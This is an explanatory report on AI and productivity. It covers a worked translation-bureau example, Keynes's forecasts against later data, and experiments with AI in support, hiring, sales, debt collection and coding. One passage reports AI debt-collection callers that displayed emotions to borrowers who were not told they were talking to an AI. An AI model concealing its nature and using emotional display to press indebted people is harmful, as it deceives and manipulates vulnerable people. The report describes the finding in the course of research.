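# AI productivity gains, the replacement of human work, and whether life without work can be fulfilling

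## The question and the economic terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work previously requiring human thought, such as translating a contract, answering a customer or writing a program. Some AI systems do one job, such as reading mammograms, while others can do many unrelated kinds of work. Both kinds let workers get more done in an hour, and both do some tasks with no person involved.

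How much does AI raise what each worker produces? What happens to growth, wages and incomes if machines take over more of the tasks people do, and eventually all of them? Would people find their lives empty if they had enough to live on but nobody needed their work?

Productivity gains could free people from work, but they could also leave people with nothing that anyone needs from them. For example, if a machine lets one person do the work of two, both people could work a shorter week, or one could be left without work.

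### One small firm

An invented translation bureau with ten employees can illustrate most of the economics. Each employee works 2,000 hours a year, and together they translate 10,000 documents, which sell for £100 each. A document takes two hours: one to draft the translation, half an hour to check it and half an hour to deal with the client. The staff earn £30 an hour. The bureau buys no materials, so its yearly income of £1,000,000 splits into £600,000 for the staff and £400,000 for the owners, who provide the office and the computers.

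Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The bureau produces 10,000 documents in 20,000 hours, so its productivity is half a document an hour. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It is 60% at the bureau, though economists usually quote it for a whole country. A translator's job is a bundle of tasks, including drafting, checking and dealing with clients.

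Now the bureau buys software. If the software writes the draft, and the translators only check it and talk to clients, the bureau has automated drafting: a machine does a task that a person used to do. Each document then needs one hour of human work, and labour productivity doubles. If the software only suggests phrases while the translator writes, the bureau has augmented drafting: a machine helps a person do a task that the person still does. If drafting then takes half as long, each document needs an hour and a half of human work, and labour productivity rises by a third. Whether software automates or augments depends on how broadly the task is defined. Software that automates drafting also augments a translator whose task is to get a contract into German.

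Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment, even if nobody has found a better way of doing anything. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain. The usual calculation weights the growth of each input by its share of income and takes what is left:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

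Suppose that in an earlier year the bureau had 10% more equipment than the year before, worked the same hours and produced 10% more documents. Labour productivity rose by 10%. The formula attributes 0.4 × 10%, or 4 percentage points, of that growth to the equipment and the other 6 to TFP. TFP is a residual, the growth that the measured inputs don't explain, so those 6 points might reflect a better way of organising the work or an error in valuing the computers.

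### How many people the firm then needs

The drafting software has doubled productivity by cutting the human time per document from two hours to one. The bureau's hours of work equal the documents it sells divided by the documents its staff produce per hour, so those hours halve, and five translators become unnecessary, only if sales stay the same.

Sales will probably rise because the price falls. Each document used to cost £60 in wages and now costs £30. If the software costs almost nothing, the owners still take £40 per document, and competition forces the bureau to pass on the saving, the price drops from £100 to £70. The effect on staff depends on how much more customers buy at £70.

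| Documents sold a year | Hours of work | People employed | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 6 | £360,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 10 | £600,000 |
| 26,000 | 26,000 | 13 | £780,000 |

A bureau that translates birth certificates for visa applications will probably end up near the top row, since cheaper translations lead few people to apply for more visas. A bureau that translates product pages for online shops could plausibly end up in the bottom row, since its customers may have left most of their pages untranslated. Economists measure how strongly sales respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If the price had halved along with the hours, an elasticity of 1 would have kept all ten people employed. But wages were only 60% of the price, so the price falls by 30%, and doubling sales to keep all ten takes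 an elasticity of about 1.9.

In every row the labour share is £30 out of £70, or 43%. Even the bureau that has hired three people and pays more in total wages gives its workers a smaller share of its income than before. Augmentation doesn't guarantee jobs either. If each document takes an hour and a half and the bureau sells 10,000 of them, it has work for seven and a half people.

The four translators who leave in the top row need not stay unemployed. Customers who save £30 a document spend it on something else, which somebody has to produce, and technology also creates new tasks. But some technologies displace workers while raising productivity too little to make up for the lost jobs. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who call these "so-so" technologies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*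 (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about AI's effect on jobs. Many economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, while many AI researchers expect systems capable of all or most cognitive tasks to replace human labour quickly, especially once robots join them.

At the bureau, that disagreement is about whether software will take over the one remaining hour of human work on each document. As long as a document takes some human time, large enough sales can keep ten people busy. If software also checks the text and deals with the client, a document takes no human time, and no volume of sales creates a job. New tasks elsewhere help only if machines cannot also do them.

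The bureau could instead keep the price at £100, sales at 10,000 and all ten people, and halve everyone's hours. If pay doubled to £60 an hour, each translator would still take home £60,000 a year for a twenty-hour week. But the bureau across the street undercuts it by selling at £70. Dasdan models this trap and derives the condition under which every firm expands output, even though firms and workers would all do better if every firm held back. The model is deliberately simple. For instance, it fixes the market's total revenue, so it excludes the case in the bottom row of the table, where customers end up spending more.

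### Keynes's forecasts

The British economist John Maynard Keynes thought that whole countries would come to work shorter hours. According to *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) began as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys, and its calculations are rough. Keynes wrote it during a slump but looked ahead to 2030. He calculated that capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and he put the improvement in technical efficiency at more than 1% a year. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. He expected "technological unemployment" along the way, as people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he thought this would be temporary.

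Keynes argued that people can meet the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbours have, although their wish to outdo those neighbours may be endless. Without major wars or a large rise in population, he thought, the struggle for subsistence could be over, or nearly so, within a hundred years.

Keynes expected that for ages to come people would need some work to be contented, so he suggested sharing out whatever was left: "Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week may put off the problem". He was not estimating how little work the economy would require. Dasdan points out that Keynes's phrasing is speculative, though later writers have mostly read it as a prediction.

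Keynes wanted to put off the problem of what people would do with themselves. He argued that human beings, with all their impulses, had evolved to solve the economic problem, and that once it was solved mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He wrote that he dreaded asking ordinary people to drop the habits of countless generations within a few decades, and he warned of a general "nervous breakdown". His thin evidence was his impressions of well-to-do wives, whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks, and of rich people with an income and no duties, most of whom seemed to him to have failed at leisure. He did think people would do better with practice.

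### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast for living standards came true ahead of time. American output in 2025 was 21.9 times its 1930 level, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026). The population grew about 2.8-fold, from 123 million in 1930 in the bureau's annual *Population* series (2026) to an average of 342 million in 2025 in its quarterly one. Output per head therefore rose 7.9-fold, and income per head rose by roughly as much, because whatever is sold is somebody's income. The bureau's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026) shows a further rise of 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which brings the multiple to about eight, the top of Keynes's range. Starting from 1930 slightly overstates the growth, because the slump had already begun; the multiple from 1929 to 2025 is 7.1. After-tax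 income per head grew slightly less than output, to 7.2 times its 1930 level by 2024, according to DBnomics' copy of the bureau's per-head accounts (2025). British growth was slower but still within Keynes's range, as Crafts puts output per head in 2011 at 5.15 times that of 1931.

Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes predicted. His fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. According to Crafts, the average British worker's annual hours fell from 2,417 in 1931 to 1,641 in 2011, a drop of about a third, where Keynes's figure implied two thirds. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table by the Japanese labour research institute JILPT, gives more recent figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2024 average annual hours per worker were 1,796 in the United States, 1,617 in Japan, 1,512 in Britain and 1,331 in Germany.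 The OECD warns in *Hours worked* against comparing countries' levels, because their sources and methods differ, but no country in the table comes near 780. The American figure has dropped by only about 4% since 1990. The average week in American private firms was 34.4 hours in October 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

Crafts defends Keynes by counting free time over a whole adult life instead of a working week. A British man aged 20 could expect 172,675 waking hours outside paid work in 1931 and 276,522 in 2011, an increase of 60%. Crafts calculates that a fifteen-hour week with retirement at 65, under the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw, would have given an increase of about 50%, so on this view Keynes underpredicted. I would put less weight on this comparison than on the raw increase, because Crafts's table shows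 that about two thirds of the gain comes in retirement, and the excess over Keynes disappears if an hour of retirement counts for only half an hour of earlier free time. The figures also cover only men and count housework as free time.

Economists have several explanations for the long working week. When pay rises, people can afford more free time, but they also give up more pay for each hour they take off. A translator whose pay doubles from £30 to £60 an hour gives up £480 instead of £240 by taking an eight-hour day off. New goods gave people new things to want, and some spending only keeps up with the neighbours, a need of the kind Keynes himself thought might never be satisfied. Crafts adds that people have to work to save for a longer old age. A British man of 65 could expect to live 11.4 more years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings to keep the same standard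 of living.

All of these explanations concern people whose labour was becoming more valuable. They could have worked less, but mostly chose, or felt obliged, to earn more. People whose labour nobody will pay for would not have that choice, so the record is poor evidence about them.

Keynes's fear about purpose has not been tested on the scale he imagined. O'Neill and colleagues examine it for AI by comparing 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the ones people found least satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, which account for language models, that pattern weakens or even reverses, and teachers and therapists are now among the exposed occupations. These estimates cover which jobs machines could affect, not actual job losses.

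### What "unfulfilling" can mean

Suppose one of the four translators who left the bureau has a secure income for life. Her life could be unfulfilling in three ways. Her days might be bad because she is bored, lonely or anxious much of the time. She might be dissatisfied with her life as a whole, which British surveys measure by asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Or her life might lack purpose or worth. She could sleep well, enjoy her garden and answer 8 to the survey question, and still believe that nothing she does matters to anybody.

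People can also feel bad while doing work they find meaningful. The parent of a newborn, for example, can be exhausted and short-tempered for months without doubting that the work matters. Losing a job could do harm in any of the three senses, because a job provides time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity as well as pay. Spence (2026) takes this list from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda in *The Future of Leisure*.

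Surveys can measure mood, life satisfaction, and people's sense of purpose, meaning whether they feel their lives have direction. Whether a life really has worth is a matter for argument, because a person can be mistaken about it. Keynes conflated these questions. His "nervous breakdown" is about mood, but even a cheerful population could have lost its "traditional purpose." The high life satisfaction of retired Britons, which Crafts cites, is better evidence against a breakdown than against a loss of purpose.

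This report first covers how much faster AI makes people in customer support, office work and programming, and how much of that speed carries through to finished products, firms and national statistics. It then explains the difference between AI for one bounded problem and AI that can take over most human work. Next it covers growth, wages and incomes, first while some tasks still need people and then when none do. After these economic questions, it discusses what people lose along with a job, how people live when they have an income without needing to earn it, and whether a life needs useful work to have meaning.

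## Customer support and office work: how AI made individual workers faster

Customer support by chat is a good place to measure whether AI makes people faster, because thousands of agents do nearly the same job, software logs every conversation, and the agent usually either solves the customer's problem or doesn't. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a large American software company that gave some of them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The often-quoted figure of 14% comes from the paper's 2023 draft.

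The company sells software for running small businesses, and about four in five of its agents work in the Philippines. A customer who can't log in or work out the payroll settings opens a chat, and an agent spends around 40 minutes diagnosing the problem. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It follows the chat and shows the agent possible replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. The agent can send, edit or ignore each suggestion, so the assistant augments the work rather than automating it.

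The company could not give everyone the assistant at once because only two people at the supplier ran the three-hour training sessions and the budget limited the number of licences. Agents on the same team therefore started in different months, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after the assistant arrived with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it.

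Comparing the two groups directly would exaggerate the effect, because the agents who got the assistant resolved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimated gain is 24% after adjusting only for month and location. It falls to 15%, or 0.30 extra problems an hour on a base of 1.97, when the same agents are tracked over time, allowing for their growing experience.

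Managers still decided which agents got the assistant first, and they might have favoured those who were about to improve anyway. A pilot in August 2020 eases this concern somewhat. The company randomly gave the assistant to about half of roughly 50 agents, and those agents improved about as much as agents in the wider rollout. But the researchers could identify only the 22 agents who had the assistant, not the control group, so they compared those 22 with all the other agents.

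Agents mostly became faster. The average chat, previously 43 minutes, was 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and customers' willingness to recommend them barely changed.

### Who gained, and why

The gains varied widely between agents. The economists ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer ratings before the assistant arrived. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour. The top fifth saw no increase, and their success rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience saw no gain. New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

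Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data. The supplier trained it on past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long that took, and marked the chats of top performers. Good agents have habits that are hard to put in a manual. For example, they tend to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids fixing the wrong thing. The model can learn such habits from examples and, during a live chat, suggest roughly what a strong agent would type next. This gives a newcomer who would have guessed a useful question to ask, while a veteran gets a version of what she was going to write anyway, or something a little worse.

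If that is right, weaker agents should start to write more like stronger ones, and they did. The economists scored how similar the two groups' messages were in meaning, with 1 being identical. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the assistant and stayed flat among those without it. This is a bigger change than it sounds, because even a single agent's messages from before and after getting the assistant scored only 0.67 against each other.

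Agents who followed more of the AI's suggestions also gained more. On average, agents followed 38% of them. The fifth of agents who followed suggestions most often in their first month became nearly 25% more productive, and the fifth who followed them least often about 10%. Agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so some of this gap may come from differences between the agents.

Some of the gain seems to have come from agents learning from the assistant, not just copying it. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a month more or less returned to their old speed. Those who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they had it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely. Breakdowns were rare, and the estimates are noisy.

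The assistant helped most with moderately unusual problems, where it cut chat times by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. The model's training data includes the most examples of common problems, but every agent has experience with those too. For a question that comes up a few times a year, the training data may include hundreds of examples while a given agent has never handled one.

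Top agents followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats slipped a little. The supplier trains the model on those chats, so if the best agents write fewer original answers, later versions could be worse at new problems. The economists found no such decline in the model during the study, but they ask whether firms should pay top agents for the data they provide.

AI can narrow the gap between newer and more experienced workers even when only their trainers use it. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a European financial firm whose software analysed every call and passed the results to the agents' trainers. Previously, a trainer had picked three calls per agent to discuss. The firm introduced the system in two of its five teams, and the researchers tracked 147 agents over about 188,000 calls.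 Calls became about 10% shorter. Newer agents improved by 17%, mainly because they put customers on hold less, and longer-serving agents improved by 7%, mainly because they used fewer filler words and hedges.

### Writing, consulting and accounting

Researchers have found similar gains in other office work, though often with less realistic tests. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18% higher. As in customer support, the weaker workers gained most.

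Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a larger trial, with 758 management consultants, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 25% faster and produced clearly better work. Consultants who had scored below average improved their scores by 43%, against 17% for the rest. The researchers also set a business problem that they expected the model to get wrong, because the right answer depended on details in interview notes that were not in the spreadsheet. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without.

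That failure matters because the consultants were skilled, and many could have found the answer without help. A fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one, and users can't reliably tell whether a task is one that AI does well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

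The evidence for accountants is more observational. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and examined the records of 79 small and medium-sized firms for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025). Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and shifted time from data entry towards advising clients. Firms using it closed their monthly books about seven and a half days sooner. But accountants who take up new software early may well be busier and better organised than those who don't, so 55% is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect.

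Taxi drivers with a tool that suggested where to find passengers spent 5% less time searching, and low-skilled drivers saved the most. In other studies, stronger workers gained more. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telesales experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot identified interested customers and the agents then tried to persuade them. The stronger agents gained more. Fouarge and colleagues cite a study of entrepreneurs in which AI helped high performers more than low performers.

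At the software company, the AI advised customer support agents throughout the job and gave weaker agents the skill they lacked. In telesales, it took over the easy part of the job and left everyone with more of the hard part, which good salespeople do better. An employer could therefore widen the gap between workers by automating the routine part of their job, or narrow it by giving them an AI adviser.

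### AI that handles the whole conversation

In most of these studies, a person did the task with help from AI. Since 2024, researchers have also tested AI systems that hold the conversation themselves. The largest clean comparison I would point to is about hiring for customer-support jobs.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires entry-level support staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly split 67,056 applications into three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and 13,396 could choose either. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a language and reasoning test, and decided whom to hire.

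Most of the recruiters expected the AI to do worse than them or about the same. Out of every 1,000 applicants interviewed by AI, 97 got an offer and 54 were still in the job a month after starting, compared with 87 and 46 out of every 1,000 interviewed by a human. In the latest version of the paper, the economists add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Jabarian and Henkel think the gains came from the AI collecting more useful information. It covered 6.8 of the 14 possible topics on average, while recruiters covered 5.5 and cut interviews short more often. A stronger pool of applicants doesn't explain the extra offers, since the AI group scored slightly lower on the language test. The gains came even though the applicant refused to carry on talking to a machine in 5% of AI interviews and the system failed in 7%. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked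 the AI, possibly because it could interview them straight away.

Hiring took 22 days when the AI did the interviews and 19 when recruiters did. The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after their own. Savings also depended on wages. The economists estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest AI price, the company breaks even there after about 8,500 interviews, and at the highest it never does.

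*Better Together* (2025) describes another hiring experiment, in which recruiters invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30–40 minute AI interview and only 1,108 completed it. Without a human interview for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the AI or the time the interview took put people off.

#### Support chats without a human agent

Customer support has proved harder to hand over to AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 support workers to supervise an AI that answered customers directly. The AI received only standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and the workers handled the rest. Supervisors could step in at any time, and monitoring software called them in when it detected that the AI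 could not handle a problem or that the customer was getting annoyed.

The AI closed 35% of its chats with no human involvement. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that a person handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |
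| Software called a person in because the AI could not solve the problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | no clear change |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Software called a person in because the customer was upset | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |

Customers whose chats the AI finished alone came back with the same problem no more often than other customers, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would have. These customers still disliked the experience. When a person took over from the AI, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start, and workers who were handed an angry customer wrote less and tried fewer solutions.

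Across all chats, including those that did not involve the AI, average length fell by only 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly. Workers also did slightly better on the chats they kept for themselves, probably because they had fewer distractions. I think the 3.2% is the more informative number for an employer in 2024, since it includes the time spent rescuing failed chats.

#### Selling and collecting debts

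*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger test of an AI sales agent, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher on average with the agent than with no chat agent. On 20 sites that already had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who talked to the AI bought, booked or made a serious enquiry, against 11.20% of those who talked to a person. Each AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as a human one. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the agent, so I would want an independent replication before relying on the comparison with staff.

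Debt collection shows why the results vary so much. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found that AI callers recovered substantially less than human callers. Having a person take over after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones.

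By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two randomised experiments in which AI callers collected 49% to 94% more from borrowers than human employees did when the AI showed an emotion that suited the situation. The company did not tell those borrowers that they were talking to an AI. Disclosure can matter a great deal. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment in which chatbots sold as well as proficient staff, but purchases fell by about 80% when the company told customers they were dealing with a chatbot. The job applicants knew they were talking to an AI and mostly didn't mind, but an applicant wants the conversation, while a borrower in arrears would usually rather avoid it.

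### From a faster task to a job

Most of these experiments tested tools that are now old. The software company's agents used an assistant from 2020–21, before ChatGPT existed, and the consultants used the GPT-4 of 2023. Alibaba's system could take on less than a tenth of chats in 2024. Newer models can do far more, so we can infer little from the 15% gain in customer support about how much a current system would help, and nothing about a system that could do the agents' work by itself.

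A gain on one task also shrinks when it is spread over a whole job. Suppose a manager spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing, and AI cuts that time by 40%. She saves four hours, or 10% of her week, and only if nobody has to spend the time checking what she wrote. Programmers' gains similarly shrink between writing code and releasing a product, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

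The experiments were also short. Alibaba's lasted 17 days, and the interview study followed new employees for a month. Effects could grow as people learn, as the outages at the software company suggest, or fade if the best workers stop contributing new answers. A team can also become more productive without its members improving. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, have registered a trial among thousands of sales and support staff at a large technology firm to test whether any gains come from workers improving or from less productive workers leaving.

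These results don't show how many people a firm will employ. The European financial firm's agents finished calls faster but did not handle more of them per day on average, because customers decide when to ring, so the agents had more spare time. As at the translation bureau, staffing depends on how much work comes in. If each agent in a support centre of 100 resolves 15% more problems an hour and customers bring no more problems, the centre needs only 87 agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the software company hired afterwards. They suggest that firms might hire more novices, now that novices are more productive, or develop AI that replaces them.

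## Software: why faster coding produced a smaller rise in finished products

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves a detailed record. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, logs every change they publish there, and app stores list every new app. Researchers can therefore compare how much faster people write code with how much more software reaches users.

Gains in coding speed and gains in finished products can differ a lot. A support agent's job is done when the customer's problem is solved, but after a programmer writes code, somebody still has to check it, fit it into the rest of the program, test it and decide whether to publish it.

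### The early trials disagreed

The first widely used AI coding tool, GitHub Copilot, appeared in June 2022. It suggested the next few lines of code as the programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which randomly gave the tool to some of 4,867 developers. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

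METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

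METR (2026) has since reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original ten now finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the newcomers 4% faster, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR considers both estimates unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided listing jobs that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

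All this probably removed from the trial the tasks and people that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks developers gained more from the tools of early 2026 than from those of early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Randomised trials become harder to run as AI tools improve, so the best recent evidence comes from observing people who chose to use them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their work and Microsoft's private data on who used its AI tools.

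GitHub's records show each step from writing code to releasing a program. A developer writes lines of code in files, then saves a group of related changes as a "commit". She submits one or more commits in a "pull request" so that colleagues can check the changes before adding them to the program. Each program has its own "repository", which the economists count as a project. From time to time, the team packages the program as a numbered "release" for people to use.

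The economists compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, take a written request, edit many files and run the code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone on a whole task and return a finished pull request. In the terms used for the translation bureau, autocomplete augments the writing of code, while agents automate much of it and leave the developer to check the result.

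The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who never visibly used it, and compared how the two changed. Suppose an adopter goes from four commits a week to eight, and her match goes from four to five. Her commits rose 100%, but 25 points of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 75%. The matched developer's figures come from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 so many people were using AI privately that a match from the same year might have been using it too.

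People often try a new tool just as they start a burst of work, which would make any tool look good. To limit this, the economists required the matched developer to have submitted a pull request on the equivalent day too. They then ran the same test on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. The effect of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents, so bursts of work could explain perhaps a fifth of the agents' effect. To exclude the first months, when people experiment, the economists reported the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

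| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Added by interactive agents | Added by autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

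Developers with all three kinds of tool made 180% more commits, but worked on only about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases. AI tends to write long-winded code, which inflates line counts but doesn't explain why releases rose less than commits. Smaller commits don't explain it either, because the average commit did not shrink.

The totals are uncertain, partly because the economists added up effects measured on different groups of developers. The 30% rise in releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. It also depends heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code. Releases rose 29% among its users, but by about 1% or less among users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code's early users may have been unusually skilled.

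The percentages are also averages that give every developer equal weight, regardless of output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. The average overstates the growth in total commits because the least active developers gained the most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active. For the most active quarter, the gains from all three generations add up to about 90%, half the headline figure.

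### Why most of the speed disappeared

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours of work, of which 30 go on writing code. The other 70 go on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it, fixing what the tests reveal and agreeing all this with other people. Now AI makes the coding five times faster. The 30 hours become 6, and the project takes 76 hours instead of 100. The team can finish 100/76, or 1.32, times as many projects, a gain of 32%. In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, output rises by a factor of

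1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding took no time, the project would still need 70 hours and the team's output would rise by 43%. To double its output, the team would have to finish each project in 50 hours. With coding at 6 hours, the other work would have to shrink from 70 hours to 44.

The calculation assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but faster coding can slow them down. If reviewing the AI's code takes an extra 10 hours, the project needs 86 hours and the gain falls to 16%. An extra 24 hours of review would eliminate the gain. AI can also shorten the other steps. Cutting those 70 hours by a fifth would save 14 hours, more than half of what the fivefold speed-up in coding saves.

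The 30% share is only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues estimated from their data how strongly each step depends on human effort. In their model, each step combines what the previous step delivers with the effort that people put in at this one. If the previous step's output is multiplied by *G* and human effort stays fixed, this step's output is multiplied by

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

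Here θ measures how much the step depends on what comes before it, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. Plenty of code can largely replace careful review when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, extra code is of little use until somebody reviews it. The best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

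Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *G* is 3.28. The formula then gives a factor of 1.54 for files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the factor for commits, and so on. The predicted rises, with the measured rises in brackets, are 54% for files (51%), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%). The fit is good, though the economists chose the two values to produce it, and they call the model highly stylised.

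With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if people put the same effort into every later step. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must have helped with some of the later steps too. The economists think the agents make commits and pull requests easier to prepare, for example by summarising changes or pointing reviewers to the relevant code. Autonomous agents submit pull requests themselves, which is probably why they raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. The slow step is therefore moving later in the process as the tools improve. Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies in the weak-link model of growth.

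The remaining work is harder to hand over to AI. A reviewer has to know whether a change will break something that another team relies on. Somebody has to judge which of ten possible features customers would pay for. Two teams whose programs share data have to agree on its format, however quickly each can write code.

### More apps, but no more use of them

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps and how much people used them. New apps on Apple's App Store numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 until early 2025, then rose to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. On Google's Play Store, which had been shrinking for years, new apps recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

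Total use of new apps did not grow, so the extra apps were mostly ones that hardly anybody used. The economists added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat on the two phone stores and kept falling on Chrome. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse, because AI made it easy to publish apps that nobody had tested or polished. Or they may be as good as earlier apps, but people have only so many hours for apps and find new ones through the same few search rankings. The economists' data can't distinguish between these explanations. If people's attention is the limit, better coding tools won't remove it.

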